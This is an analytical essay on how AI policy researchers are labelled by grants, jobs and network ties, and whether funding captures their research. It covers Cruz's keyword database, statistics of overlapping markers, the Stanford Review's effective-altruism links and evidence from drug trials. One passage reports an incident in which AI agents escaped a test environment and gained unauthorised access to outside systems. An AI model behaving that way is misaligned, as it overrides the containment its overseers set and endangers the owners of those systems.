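ProPublica used a language model to find grants that seemed not to fit the accusation, and its reporters then read the full summaries. One grant was for a study of how mint plants evolved, which apparently made the list because the plants "diversify" and the project would support a young "female" scientist. A project on sensors for infectious diseases used "POC" to mean "point of care", while Cruz's staff were presumably looking for "people of color". Another, on a device to stop severe bleeding, mentioned "trauma". The search terms also included "biases", which has technical meanings in statistics and machine learning. The staff had tried to remove such errors but had not read every grant. WBHM's *Sen. Ted Cruz’s list of ‘woke’ science includes self-driving cars* reported that the database also included work on making self-driving vehicles safer.

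Some researchers were flagged for words they hadn't written. Dominic Boyer, an anthropologist at Rice University, was studying how to reduce flooding in Houston. The flagged terms in his grant may have come from the NSF's standard description of the funding programme, which the agency wrote during Trump's first term. More than two dozen other grants on the list contained the same description.

The only estimate of the overall error rate comes from a blog post, Astral Codex Ten's *Only About 40% Of The Cruz "Woke Science" Database Is Woke Science*. Its author read 100 grants chosen at random from the database and judged that 40 fitted Cruz's description, 20 were borderline and 40 did not fit. This was one person's reading of a loaded word, "woke", and with a sample of 100, both 40 per cent figures are uncertain by about ten points either way. But he agreed with Cruz that the government had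 paid for a lot of worthless work of this kind, so he had no obvious wish to find errors.

He attributed about 90 per cent of the mistakes to scientists adding a sentence to an otherwise technical proposal to say that the work might help women or minorities, probably because they expected the NSF to reward it. One proposal about security flaws in battery-free devices ended with a promise to help women in computer science through work with schools. If he is right, the keywords often reflected what applicants thought the funder wanted to hear. AI researchers have the same reason to adapt their wording when they apply to a foundation worried about catastrophe, or to one worried about inequality.

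Federal agencies later used such searches to cancel grants. In July 2026, in a lawsuit by University of California researchers, several agencies confirmed that they had cut projects that "expressed, or were presumed to express, viewpoints disfavored by the Administration", Higher Ed Dive reported. They also acknowledged using "general criteria" and not assessing each grant individually. The NSF told the court that it had taken its search terms from Cruz's report. *Science under Threat?* (2026) analysed 197 basic terms, 130 of which appear directly in Cruz's list.

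Searches like these are more likely to flag research on AI ethics than research on AI safety. Cruz's list contained "discrimination" and "injustice", and the National Endowment for the Humanities searched for "environmental justice". Roytburg and Miller's ethics keywords include "algorithmic discrimination" and "environmental justice", while few of their safety keywords resemble anything in the agencies' lists. A project that tested a hiring tool for discrimination could have been flagged whether its author was a campaigner or an engineer whom the tool's maker had asked to check it.

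According to CalMatters' *White House admits it used keywords to kill billions*, the agencies had cancelled more than a thousand grants at the University of California, and lawyers for the researchers argued that the searches violated the researchers' freedom of speech. Lower courts found that the cuts probably violated it. On 16 November 2026 the Supreme Court declined to hear the administration's appeal, leaving those rulings in place while the case continues (ABC News, *Supreme Court rebuffs Trump administration appeal over DEI funding cuts*, 2026).

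In December 2025, the National Institutes of Health (NIH), which funds medical research, began screening grant applications for at least 235 terms. Another lawsuit alleges that NIH built the list from words that were common in the grants it had terminated earlier that year, according to *Still funded, no longer counted* (2026). NIH had used keywords such as "health equity" to choose some of those grants for termination. If the allegation is true, harmless words that happened to appear in those grants could now count against new applicants.

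NIH had also told staff in March 2025 to have "DEI language" removed from grants that did not support DEI activities. Scientists with such grants could therefore keep their projects by changing the wording, and a later keyword search would classify the same research differently.

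## Do several weak markers add up to a reliable label?

Critics usually base a label on several markers, such as a grant, a fellowship and an old job, which together look far more convincing than any one of them. How convincing the combination should be depends on whether each marker adds new information or repeats the others.

### An example with invented numbers

In a hypothetical group of 100 governance researchers, 30 put catastrophic risk first. Of those 30, 70 per cent have taken a certain funder's money, which makes 21 people. Of the other 70, 30 per cent have taken it, which also makes 21. An observer who assumes that all 42 funded researchers put catastrophic risk first mislabels 21 of them, even though the funding is evidence and raises the chance from 30 to 50 per cent.

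A second marker, such as a past employer, makes the label more reliable if it has the same rates as the first and is independent of it. Independence means that, among researchers with the same view, those who took the money are no more likely than the rest to have worked for that employer. About 15 of the 21 funded researchers who hold the view would then have both markers, as would about 6 of the 21 who don't, so the label would be right for about 70 per cent of researchers with both. Each further independent marker with these rates multiplies the odds that the label is right by 7/3, the ratio of the two rates.

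| Independent markers found | Researchers who have them all | Of these, put catastrophic risk first | Label is right |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 42 | 21 | 50% |
| 2 | 21 | 14.7 | 70% |
| 3 | 12.2 | 10.3 | 84% |
| 4 | 7.8 | 7.2 | 93% |
| 5 | 5.2 | 5.0 | 97% |

Requiring five independent markers would make the label very reliable, but it would fit only about five people and miss 25 of the 30 who hold the view.

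But suppose the second marker is a fellowship that the same funder pays for, and that all 42 researchers got their money through it. Checking for the fellowship then turns up the same 42 people, and the label is still right only half the time. If a few had received the money another way, the share of correct labels might change slightly.

Observers can also go wrong by reporting only the markers they find. In this example, a missing marker lowers the odds as much as a matching one raises them, so a researcher with two markers out of four still has a 30 per cent chance of holding the view, the same as before the check. Suppose an observer checks five independent markers and labels everyone who has at least two. The observer will label 29 of the 30 researchers who hold the view and 33 of the 70 who don't, so the label will be right only 47 per cent of the time. A reader who is told about two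 matches but not the three missing markers will think the evidence is much stronger than it is.

### Why real markers overlap

A researcher's fellowship may lead to a job at an institute with the same funder. Colleagues there become co-authors, and after a few years they probably all use the same vocabulary. An observer could then count five markers that all go back to one successful application. Members of Horizon's first class, for instance, got a fellowship and Open Philanthropy's money in a single step.

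Staff also move between institutes and funders. According to Open Philanthropy's staff profile *Ryan Fugate*, the chief of staff of its AI governance team joined in June 2025 from GovAI, where he had been director of operations. If a former GovAI colleague later got a grant, an observer could count the grant and the personal connection as separate ties to the funder.

Overlapping markers can still add some evidence about a researcher's views. A researcher who disliked the funder's ideas might take one grant and leave, so one who stays for a second grant and a job is somewhat more likely to agree with those ideas. Estimating how much more likely would require knowing how often the markers occur together among researchers whose views are known.

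### The Stanford Review's links

In the Stanford Review on 29 October 2026, Wang presented the campaign for slower AI development as a premeditated effort by effective altruists. The article starts with an incident that OpenAI and Hugging Face disclosed on 21 July, in which OpenAI's agents escaped a test environment and gained unauthorised access to outside systems. Two days later, Democrat Ted Lieu and Republican Jay Obernolte each introduced an AI bill in the House. On 28 July, 1,300 employees of the leading American AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier*, an open letter asking the government to slow the automation of AI development. Two non-profits, Guidelight AI Standards and Encode AI, supported the letter, and Wang traces both to effective altruism.

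One of Guidelight's leaders, Page Hedley, has had an account on the Effective Altruism Forum since 2015. Wang also attributes to Hedley a talk at the movement's 2016 conference in San Francisco. The speaker, under the name Michael Page, argued that the intellectual difficulty of effective altruism was an asset. The talk is the best evidence in the article because the speaker was speaking to the movement about itself. But it is ten years old, and it doesn't show what Hedley thinks governments should do about AI.

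The next link is Hedley's job at Longview Philanthropy, which had received $17.9 million from the FTX Future Fund, the charitable fund of the cryptocurrency entrepreneur Sam Bankman-Fried. *Page Hedley*, a career profile on The Org, dates the job from April 2024 to April 2025. The fund had collapsed along with Bankman-Fried's company in November 2022, more than a year before Hedley arrived, so mentioning the gift mainly connects Hedley with a notorious name.

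Hedley also advises the Forecasting Research Institute, which gets most of its money from Coefficient Giving. Wang could have added an earlier research fellowship at CSET, listed in The Org's profile. But CSET's main funder was Open Philanthropy, as Coefficient Giving was then called, so the two jobs overlap as the grant and the fellowship do in the invented example.

The profile also includes a spell at OpenAI as "Policy and Ethics Advisor", a title that could suggest the other camp. Hedley's published work is more informative than any of these jobs. *Page Hedley and Gad Weiss on OpenAI's Latest Corporate Governance Pivot* (Frazier, Rozenshtein and colleagues, 2025) introduces Hedley as co-author of a letter urging state attorneys general to stop OpenAI's planned restructuring. Anyone can read the letter to see what Hedley wanted public officials to do.

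Wang links Steven Adler, Guidelight's founder, to effective altruism in two ways. The first is through the Roots of Progress Institute, where Wang says Adler worked. The institute's *Steven Adler* describes him as a fellow. *The Roots of Progress Fellowship*, also from the institute, describes an open-application programme that draws several hundred applicants a year and gives writers feedback from editors and each other. That makes Adler more like a former student of the institute than a former employee.

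The second route is Adler's 22 April donation to the Jobs and Democracy PAC, a political committee. Most of the committee's money came from a group called Public First, and most of Public First's came from Anthropic. Adler and Anthropic therefore both helped fund the committee, but linking Adler to effective altruism this way also requires a tie between Anthropic and the movement, which Anthropic's chief executive denies.

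Independent markers about one person strengthen each other, but a label inferred through a chain of people or organisations becomes less reliable with each step, because each step could be wrong. If each step were right four times in five, and one wrong step were enough to spoil the result, a label that passed through four steps would be right only about 41 per cent of the time.

Readers can learn what Adler thinks from his own words, without relying on a chain of connections. In his profile at the institute, he calls himself "an AI safety researcher" who wants to avoid possible catastrophes. In comments on LessWrong, a forum about reasoning and AI, he argued that a joint statement by leading AI companies would make the government more likely to halt companies that refused to comply. Those comments are direct evidence that he is open to the kind of intervention that worries Wang. Neither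 the comments nor having a LessWrong account shows that he belongs to effective altruism.

Wang links Encode AI to the movement through its disclosed donors, including the Survival and Flourishing Fund, and the two members of Congress to Anthropic through political donations. Anthropic ranks second among Lieu's contributors for 2025–26 and first among Obernolte's. US law bars companies from giving directly to candidates, so these rankings are based on donations from employees and political committees.

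Even if all of Wang's links were sound, they would concern two people at one supporting organisation, the donors of another, and two politicians, and would do very little to explain why 1,300 employees signed the letter.

### Is Jason Crawford an effective altruist?

Wang's first link between Adler and the movement is Jason Crawford, the founder of the Roots of Progress Institute, whom the article calls a "fellow effective altruist" without citing a source. Several markers do suggest that he is one. In *AMA*, a question-and-answer session on the Effective Altruism Forum, Crawford (2020) named Open Philanthropy, the Long-Term Future Fund and the investor Jaan Tallinn among his funders. Tallinn gave through the Survival and Flourishing Fund, which Wang also uses to link Encode AI to the movement.

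Crawford describes himself very differently. *The EA-Progress Studies War is Here, and It's a Constructive Dialogue!* (Collier and Crawford, June 2024) compares effective altruism with the progress movement, which wants faster scientific, technological and economic growth. Crawford wrote there, "I am neither a utilitarian nor an altruist", and called his morality a kind of enlightened egoism. He also rejected the conclusion of Peter Singer's drowning child argument, a founding idea of effective altruism. Singer argues that anyone who would ruin their clothes to save a child from a pond should make similar sacrifices for poor people far away. Crawford thinks people must save the child but need not make the equivalent sacrifice for strangers abroad.

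Crawford also disagrees with much of what Wang says the movement wants. He supports testing AI models before release, monitoring them afterwards and planning for dangerous capabilities. But he opposes new agencies to regulate AI, particularly any with the power to approve systems before release, and licences for chips, computing clusters and training runs. He warned that the wish to steer technology towards safer inventions "quickly slides into generic calls to slow, pause, or halt progress", and he thought this was already happening in AI. Wang has therefore linked Adler to a campaign for a slowdown through a man who had criticised such campaigns two years earlier.

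Crawford acknowledges that the progress studies and effective altruism communities overlap. In *All of Trey Causey's Comments + Replies*, Causey asked him whether the two had become too closely associated. Crawford replied that he had known "nothing about EA" when he became interested in progress, and that the two groups later discovered each other and had a lot to talk about.

His co-author, Clara Collier, offers a likely explanation for at least one of the grants. Open Philanthropy also funds innovation policy and research into how science works, so it could support a writer on the history of technology without sharing his ethics or his views on AI.

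Crawford appears to be a false positive, because he set out these disagreements in detail years before he had any reason to answer the Stanford Review, and partly on the movement's own forum. He could still have misdescribed his own beliefs.

### The case for mapping networks

Some journalists and critics map who funds, employs and advises whom. The best reason to do so is that readers and politicians can mistake several voices with one backer for independent agreement. Suppose a senator reads a think tank report, consults a forecasting institute and asks a fellow in her own office, and all three recommend the same rule. If one foundation pays for all of them, their agreement is weaker evidence than it looks, even if each is sincere, because the foundation may have chosen all three for the same outlook. Counting such advisers is a poor guide to what experts think, just as counting overlapping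 markers is a poor guide to one person's views, because the items counted are not independent.

Maps can also reveal patterns that a single case doesn't show. Washington Examiner's *Tech donors fund media fellowship shaping coverage of their pet issue* examined the Tarbell Center for AI Journalism, which places reporters at news organisations including Bloomberg, TIME, the Guardian and NBC News and pays their salaries. It describes four of the center's donors as strongly connected to effective altruism: the Future of Life Institute, Open Philanthropy, the Survival and Flourishing Fund and the EA Infrastructure Fund. One article by one of these reporters would not look unusual, but a reader who saw the whole list could reasonably ask whether newsrooms disclose who pays the reporters, and whether they would cover AI differently if they paid the reporters themselves.

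Another reason to draw maps is that some people hold several roles, and readers can't weigh a role they don't know about. Naked Capitalism's *“Effective Altruism” Network Infiltrates Congress, Federal Agencies* (2023) defended Politico's reporting on the grounds that most of the main players "wear many hats" and have links to more than one influential group. An expert may testify as the head of a research institute while also helping to oversee a company, as Jason Matheny did when he led RAND and served on Anthropic's trust.

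Coordination also happens, often openly. Two non-profits helped with *Pacing the Frontier*, and the letter's organisers acknowledged them. Wang makes the stronger claim that the effort was premeditated. The speed of events is weak evidence for this, since campaigners and congressional staff often have proposals ready for when the public starts paying attention. Obernolte's bill, for example, was an amended version of an existing one. Shared drafts, messages from before the incident or a grant that required the campaign would be much better evidence.

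### From the network to its members

A map can show that an institute depends on one donor, that two apparently separate groups share a funder, or that an adviser has an undeclared role. Anyone with the records can check these facts, but they concern organisations and money and don't reveal what a person in the network believes.

Knowing that someone is an effective altruist would not settle which policies they support either. Collier considers herself an effective altruist but says she is not a longtermist and has no ideological commitment for or against any particular AI policy. She thinks competent regulators can be good for an industry, as in aviation. She also thinks effective altruists have no single set of opinions on AI policy, because they disagree about the facts.

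Critics have drawn conflicting political conclusions from much of the same network. Eva Roytburg (2025), a Fortune journalist and not the Roytburg of the co-authorship study, reported that David Sacks, then President Trump's AI adviser, blamed distrust of AI on a $1 billion plot by a "Doomer Industrial Complex". In his account, donors linked to effective altruism had turned the public against the industry. Naked Capitalism had used much of the same network to argue that effective altruists were steering Congress towards policies that favoured Silicon Valley, and Williams thinks the movement is too close to AI companies and too willing to hand the future to AI. The links show that these people and organisations are connected, but not whose interests the connections serve.

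Such maps would be more useful if whoever draws them ran the same search on people on the other side of the dispute. Crawford would appear on the maps of both sides. If opponents of a slowdown had forum accounts, shared donors and old jobs at the same institutes about as often as its supporters, those ties would not help identify who supports a slowdown.

### Three researchers with conflicting markers

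About half of the repeat authors in the co-authorship study mixed the keywords of the two fields, so researchers whose markers conflict may be common. Adler, Rosie Campbell and Miles Brundage have all worked on AI governance at OpenAI, but each has described that work, or what came after it, in a way readers would not expect from the employer's name.

Adler's fellowship suggests enthusiasm for technology, while his former job running tests for dangerous capabilities suggests fear of it. His vocabulary is mixed too. *Steven Adler*, a profile from the research training programme MATS, describes his work on "personhood credentials", which would let people prove online that they are human without giving up their privacy. An observer who saw only that project might think he researches privacy and surveillance. The title of his July 2025 post in *Clear-Eyed AI*, "AI safety and progress don't have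 to be enemies", suggests why he saw no contradiction.

Campbell has the same fellowship and the same concern about catastrophe, but a different relationship with the company. In Roots of Progress Institute's *Rosie Campbell*, she says she left research engineering in 2017 to work on where AI was heading, because she thought it could bring "abundance and flourishing" or catastrophe. She describes her job as leading an OpenAI team that looks for important, neglected policy issues. Her employer could get her labelled an industry advocate, her fellowship an optimist about technology, and the word "catastrophic" a member of the safety camp. Her sentence about the two possible outcomes fits both the optimism and the worry.

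Brundage advised OpenAI on how ready it and the rest of the world were for artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that can do most intellectual work as well as people. He counted the ability to regulate OpenAI as part of the world's readiness. His role would lead many observers to put him in the safety camp, while his salary would lead others to expect him to defend the company. In *Why I'm Leaving OpenAI and What I'm Doing Next*, he wrote that he had tried to be impartial but was sure there had been "some bias". He wanted more people independent of the industry in policy debates, and he left intending to become one.

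## Does a funding tie mean the research is captured?

Critics claim that AI policy research is captured in three different ways. Some say that philanthropies worried about catastrophic AI serve the AI companies. Others say that these philanthropies work against the industry and want heavy regulation. A third group says that technology companies' money makes research on AI ethics less critical of the industry. These claims imply different things about what researchers with these ties will write and support.

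| Claim | What it predicts | What would count against it |
|---|---|---|
| Safety philanthropy serves AI companies | Grantees support rules that protect the leading companies | Grantees support rules that those companies oppose |
| Safety philanthropy works against the industry | Grantees support rules that restrict AI, and companies resist them | Leading companies ask for the same rules |
| Company money tames AI ethics | Researchers with company money avoid subjects or conclusions that threaten companies | Similar researchers without it choose the same subjects and reach the same conclusions |

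### The same ties, read in opposite ways

The two claims about philanthropy contradict each other but rest on mostly the same facts. In 2023 *How a billionaire-backed network of AI advisers took over Washington* described close ties between Open Philanthropy and AI companies, beyond its grant to OpenAI. Dustin Moskovitz had joined a $124 million investment in Anthropic in 2021. Luke Muehlhauser, who worked on AI governance at Open Philanthropy, sat on Anthropic's four-member board. Open Philanthropy's former chief executive, Holden Karnofsky, was married to Anthropic's president, Daniela Amodei, and had once shared a home with its chief executive, Dario Amodei. OpenAI's head, Sam Altman, had led a $50 million investment in Moskovitz's software company, Asana. Anyone who sees these ties as a financial interest will expect Open Philanthropy's grantees to be lenient with the companies.

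In *The Dangerous Ideology Behind the AI Warnings*, Sankar (2026) also wrote of "overlapping institutions and fortunes", but he thought effective altruists were using them to restrict the public's access to AI. He compared effective altruists to Lenin's vanguard, a small group of revolutionaries who claimed a special right to make others obey. Sankar is an executive at Palantir, which sells AI software to governments and companies, so he has a financial interest in how governments regulate AI. That doesn't make him wrong, any more than Moskovitz's investment makes Open Philanthropy's grantees wrong.

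Moves between jobs are just as ambiguous. Carlsmith (2025), in *Leaving Open Philanthropy, going to Anthropic*, explained that he was joining Anthropic to help design the character of its AI model, Claude. At Open Philanthropy he had led a team that examined the beliefs behind the funder's priorities, including whether advanced AI would come soon and be dangerous. Critics who think the companies have captured the funder could see his new job as a reward, while those who think the funder wants to control the industry could see it as a way into the company. The policies that people with these ties asked governments to adopt are better evidence of whether their research is captured.

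### Who wanted licences in 2023

In 2023 Senators Richard Blumenthal and Josh Hawley proposed requiring companies to have a government licence to work on advanced AI. Deborah Raji told Politico that only some companies could meet the requirements, so licensing "concentrates existing monopolies and entrenches them even further". She named OpenAI and Anthropic among the likely winners. Suresh Venkatasubramanian also thought limits on who could do "risky" AI work would favour today's leading companies. In his view, Open Philanthropy's allies were frightening lawmakers and then presenting themselves as the only people who could help.

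Mike Levine of Open Philanthropy replied that the costs would fall on "companies that already have vast resources, like OpenAI and Anthropic". He argued that start-ups and independent researchers would gain an advantage because their less dangerous systems would not need a licence. Politico reported that many AI experts disagreed.

Raji and Levine could both be partly right. Suppose a licence costs $20 million a year, and only companies that spend at least $500 million on training a model need one. A start-up that spends $30 million pays nothing, as Levine said. A leading company that spends $2 billion pays an extra 1 per cent. But a start-up that grows to the threshold pays an extra 4 per cent and must wait for regulatory approval that its established rivals already have, which supports Raji's argument. The overall effect on competition would depend on the threshold, the cost of the licence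 and how quickly the regulator dealt with newcomers.

Even if licensing helped the leading companies, this wouldn't show that those companies had captured the people who proposed it. Someone who sincerely feared advanced AI and had never taken a grant could support a rule that happened to protect OpenAI.

Jeff Alstott of RAND drew more attention than any other researcher. On 19 April 2023 he emailed a detailed licensing proposal to several members of the Omidyar Network, which Politico described as a network of policy groups. The proposal was meant to "constrain the proliferation" of advanced AI systems. Alstott said he had already shared it with about 40 congressional staff from both parties. He stressed that it was not a RAND report and asked recipients to keep it, and his name, off the public internet. RAND's spokesman explained that the document was not yet final.

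Open Philanthropy had made a grant to RAND for AI research that month, but the timing proves little. Alstott may well have started work on a plan this detailed before the money arrived, and RAND denied that the grants affected its recommendations. The request for secrecy is more troubling, because congressional staff could have passed on the ideas without anyone outside knowing their source. However, Alstott also sent the plan to people connected with the Omidyar Network, which has funded the AI Now Institute. That would be an odd choice if he wanted to keep the plan within Open Philanthropy's circle.

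The companies were divided over licensing. Altman had urged Congress to license developers of advanced AI, but in June 2023 Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, wrote on Twitter that he opposed licensing because it "looks like picking winners". RAND's head, Jason Matheny, recommended licensing and became a trustee of Anthropic that September. Paul Scharre of CNAS, whose work Open Philanthropy had funded, also supported licensing.

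Open Philanthropy's personal ties to Anthropic were closer than its ties to OpenAI, yet Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark opposed the licensing policy that several of the funder's grantees supported. This counts against the idea of a single network working for both companies. The head of OpenAI also wanted licences, which undermines the claim that safety philanthropy is simply against the industry. Clark's post is limited evidence, because a public remark is easy to make and Anthropic would not discuss its policy goals with Politico on the record. The dispute shows that people with ties to one funder disagreed about a major policy, but not why each of them took the position they did.

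### Can effective altruists restrain AI companies?

Williams made a different argument in November 2026, writing that effective altruists could not stop the AI industry because their movement had too many ties to it and was too ready to let AI take charge of the future. Williams concluded that "humanists" should take the lead. The article discusses conflicts of interest, Anthropic's plan to sell shares to the public and a ban on superintelligence (AI far more capable than people). An argument like this can hold even if effective altruists sincerely fear AI, because people may hesitate to stop a company that employs their friends or enriches their donors.

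Torres (2026), in *Anthropic's IPO and Why You Don't Hate Effective Altruism Enough*, predicted that the share sale would bring "billions and billions of dollars" to effective altruism. Torres called Anthropic "basically an EA organization", though Dario Amodei has denied any link. Moskovitz told Politico in 2023 that any profit from his Anthropic investment would go to his philanthropic work. He would not profit personally, but his philanthropy would have more to give away if Anthropic did well, so its grantees could have an indirect interest in the company's success.

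*AI Safety Is Not A Corporate Plot* (Alexander, 2026) is the fullest reply to suspicions like these, though it appeared a month before Williams's article and addressed a cruder version of them. Alexander was replying to commentators who thought AI companies warned of disaster to raise their share prices, distract people from present harms or get rules that shut out rivals. He first argued that experts outside the companies are just as worried. He cited a 2024 survey of 1,580 researchers, mostly academics, who had presented papers at large AI conferences. More than half thought there was at least a 10 per cent chance that AI would cause human extinction or a similarly severe and permanent loss of human power.

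Alexander also pointed out that company leaders had been worried before they had anything to sell. Amodei took part in a long debate about the danger of superintelligence in 2013, when he did not work in technology and neither OpenAI nor Anthropic existed. In 2017, as an OpenAI employee, he said publicly that he feared a race in which safety would suffer. Other people gave up or risked money to speak out. Daniel Kokotajlo left OpenAI in 2024 and refused to sign a promise not to criticise it, although this could have cost him $2 million in shares.

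This is good evidence that the companies did not invent the fear of AI. Some details are weaker. Alexander says Geoffrey Hinton had no affiliation with a major AI company, but Hinton worked at Google until he resigned. Showing that the fear is sincere also does not answer Williams's objection. Amodei warned about a race in 2017 and now runs one of the companies in it. Kokotajlo's case supports both sides, because he was willing to speak at great cost, but OpenAI's terms gave departing employees a strong financial reason to keep quiet.

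Public criticism of Anthropic by people who work on AI safety is a more direct reply. In *Suicidal Compassion*, Hendrycks (2026) accused utilitarians at AI companies of imagining a cosmos full of blissful AIs and being willing to risk human extinction to achieve it. He directs the Center for AI Safety, which received a grant from Open Philanthropy in 2022. In *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, Mowshowitz (2026), who writes a widely read newsletter about AI, judged that Anthropic's leaked draft bill was not clearly better than no new law, given how much state law it would have overridden. These criticisms show that the field includes people who will attack the companies in public. They don't show that funding never discourages dissent. The center's grant was almost four years old, for instance, and Hendrycks may have had little reason to expect another.

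### How much company money goes to AI ethics researchers

*The Grey Hoodie Project* (Abdalla and Abdalla, 2020) is the best-known study of company money in AI ethics. It covers the 267 tenure-track research professors of computer science at MIT, Stanford, Berkeley and the University of Toronto. Abdalla and Abdalla used personal websites and CVs to record whether each had ever received a grant or award from any of 14 technology companies. They also recorded wider ties, including company-funded doctorates, internships and consulting. Professors counted as working on AI ethics if they had published at least one paper on the subject between January 2015 and April 2020.

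| | All professors | AI | AI ethics |
|---|---|---|---|
| Received a company grant or award | 77 of 149 (52%) | 48 of 83 (58%) | 19 of 33 (58%) |
| Had any financial tie, past or present | 125 of 148 (84%) | 75 of 85 (88%) | 32 of 33 (97%) |

These percentages leave out professors whose websites gave too little information, including 16 of the 49 ethics professors in the case of grants and awards. The true share could be anywhere from 39 per cent, if none of the 16 had received company money, to 71 per cent, if all of them had. The ethics professors were no more likely than AI professors in general to have received a company grant, so the companies may have been paying for AI research of all kinds without singling out ethics.

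*Confronting Power and Corporate Capture at the FAccT Conference* (Young, Katell and Krafft, 2022) later overstated this result, citing it as evidence that "a large majority" of AI ethics faculty at leading American departments had taken such money. The actual figure was 19 of the 33 faculty whose funding was known, and one of the four universities is Canadian.

Abdalla and Abdalla did not compare what funded and unfunded professors wrote, so their study can't show that the money made anyone less critical. They argued that companies can influence research without intending to, when researchers adapt their proposals to what a company is likely to fund. They did not claim that the companies intended this influence. They also pointed out that Google itself had cast doubt on a critic's research because Oracle, a rival company, had paid for it.

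Later research suggests that the share depends heavily on what is counted. *Big Tech-Funded AI Papers Have Higher Citation Impact* (Gnewuch and Ruas, 2025) examined 49,811 papers from ten leading AI conferences between 1998 and 2022, and counted only funding that the papers acknowledged. About 10 per cent of those published from 2018 to 2022 acknowledged company funding, with the share peaking at 11 per cent in 2020 and falling to 9 per cent by 2022. Abdalla and Abdalla's measure is broader, because a professor who once won a company award is counted permanently. Gnewuch and Ruas's figure is a minimum, because some authors leave funders out, and it covers AI research in general.

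Gnewuch and Ruas also found that 12 per cent of company-funded papers were highly cited, compared with 4 per cent of papers with other funding and 2 per cent of papers with no funding. Companies may improve research by supplying computing power, or they may choose to fund researchers who were already successful.

### A company audit at an ethics conference

Young and colleagues examined how company money might have affected a 2021 FAccT paper about software that Pymetrics sold to screen job applicants. Pymetrics had funded the university researchers and set the criteria for their audit. Four of the paper's eight authors worked for the company, including its chief executive.

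The paper reported that the software met the four-fifths rule, an American guideline. If half the applicants from the most successful group pass a test, at least 40 per cent of every other group should pass. Young and colleagues objected that this definition of fairness was narrow and that the company had chosen it. They thought the team probably wouldn't have submitted the paper if the software had failed. Pymetrics later advertised its product as "independently audited".

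The paper disclosed the arrangement, and Young and colleagues accepted that an independent team might have reached the same result. But readers of the advertising could easily have believed that the auditors had chosen what to test, which is a serious problem even if every number in the paper is correct.

Young and colleagues then extended the charge to the whole conference. At least nine members of its steering committee worked for technology companies, and its sponsors in 2021 included Google DeepMind, Facebook, Microsoft and OpenAI. Young and colleagues argued that these ties kept out people who had been harmed by AI and discouraged political criticism of companies. That claim is harder to establish from a single paper, which they chose because of its conflicts of interest. The Ford and MacArthur foundations also sponsored the conference that year.

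FAccT also published "On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots" in 2021, despite Google's objections, and in 2022 it published Young and colleagues' attack on FAccT itself. A conference under tight corporate control probably would not have published either paper. Young and colleagues discuss scholars who think universities absorb criticism and gain legitimacy from it. That may be true, but no evidence could count against the charge of capture if both silence and open criticism are treated as signs of it.

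### What drug trials show about sponsors

Medicine has much better evidence that sponsors affect results. Cochrane's *Industry sponsorship and research outcome* combined 75 papers that compared company-sponsored studies of drugs and medical devices with studies that had other sponsors. Company-sponsored studies were 1.27 times as likely to find that the product worked (95 per cent confidence interval 1.17 to 1.37) and 1.34 times as likely to reach a favourable overall conclusion (1.19 to 1.51). If 50 of every 100 studies with other sponsors favoured a product, these ratios would mean about 64 favourable results and 67 favourable conclusions in every 100 company-sponsored studies.

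Cochrane rated the evidence on results as moderate in quality and the evidence on conclusions as low. It found no clear difference in reported harms, but only four papers had examined them. The company-sponsored studies did not look worse by the usual standards, and they were better at keeping participants and researchers from knowing who received which treatment, which guards against bias. But their conclusions matched their results less often, so a careful reader could approve of a study's methods and still miss the sponsor's effect.

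More recent figures show the same pattern. Among 409 company-sponsored trials in *Industry Involvement and Transparency in the Most Cited Clinical Trials, 2019-2022*, results favoured the sponsor in 92 per cent of those with only company money and 80 per cent of those that also had other funders. *Association between funding source, methodological quality and research outcomes*, a review of 67 infant formula trials, found no significant link between funding and conclusions. But conclusions were positive in 32 of its 40 company-sponsored trials, compared with seven of the 11 with declared independent funding. That ratio, 1.26, is close to Cochrane's, so the review may have had too few trials to detect an effect.

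Sismondo (2021), in *Epistemic Corruption, the Pharmaceutical Industry, and the Body of Medical Science*, explains why money can have this effect in medicine. "Funding is rarely just funding", he writes, because drug companies and their contractors usually design, run, analyse and write up the trials they pay for. They can compare a new drug with a weak alternative or leave a disappointing trial unpublished. Selection could also contribute, since companies have good reason to spend money on drugs they expect to succeed.

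The Pymetrics audit fits this pattern well, because the company paid for a test of its own product, limited what the auditors could examine and supplied half the authors. A foundation that gives an institute unrestricted money has much less control. The foundation may still affect the work, but we can't tell how much from Cochrane's ratios.

Policy research also lacks a clear equivalent of a favourable result. A drug company wants its drug to look safe and effective, so researchers can easily tell which findings help it. To calculate a similar ratio for work on AI licensing, someone would first have to decide which conclusion helped Open Philanthropy. Raji would expect Open Philanthropy to gain from licences that protected Anthropic, while Levine argued that Anthropic would bear the costs. Medical researchers can also compare many trials of similar drugs, but two papers on AI liability may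 address such different questions that comparing their conclusions means little.

### How funders decide which questions get asked

A funder can also shape a field by choosing which questions to pay for, without changing any researcher's conclusions. Abdalla and Abdalla describe how the tobacco industry's research council spent much of its money on subjects other than the effects of smoking, such as the basic science of cancer. Its lawyers rejected proposals that acknowledged nicotine was addictive. The industry also funded research into other possible causes of lung cancer, such as keeping pet birds. Many of these studies were good science, but together they directed attention away from cigarettes.

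Critics make a similar charge about safety philanthropy. Gebru (2022), in *Effective Altruism Is Pushing a Dangerous Brand of ‘AI Safety’*, wrote that effective altruism was driving the research agenda in AI. Venkatasubramanian said this mattered in Washington because Congress might deal with AI only once before losing interest, so time spent on distant risks could use up its one chance to address present harms.

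Similar concerns exist about companies. A respondent to a survey in *Four Years of FAccT* (2022) said that some questions "are not asked or are difficult to ask within industrial research". *Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research* (Strauss, Moure and colleagues, 2025) compared 1,178 papers on safety and reliability from five leading AI companies and six universities. The companies' research increasingly concentrated on testing models and making them behave as intended before release, and paid less attention to problems that appear once people use the models, such as bias. The study covers research by the companies' own staff, so it doesn't show that grants to outsiders have the same effect.

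Selection alone can cause such a shift. Suppose ten researchers study how AI might escape human control, ten study bias in hiring, and each writes one paper a year. If a foundation pays for assistants so that the first ten can each write two, the field will produce twice as many papers on loss of control as on hiring bias, even though no researcher has changed their subject or their mind. A senator who judged the importance of each problem by the number of papers could be misled.

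Foundations exist partly to direct money to neglected problems, and the members of Humanity AI do this too. It becomes capture only if the resulting gaps in research serve the funder's interests. For example, a foundation with a stake in Anthropic might pay for many studies of dangerous AI capabilities but none on whether AI companies are too powerful.

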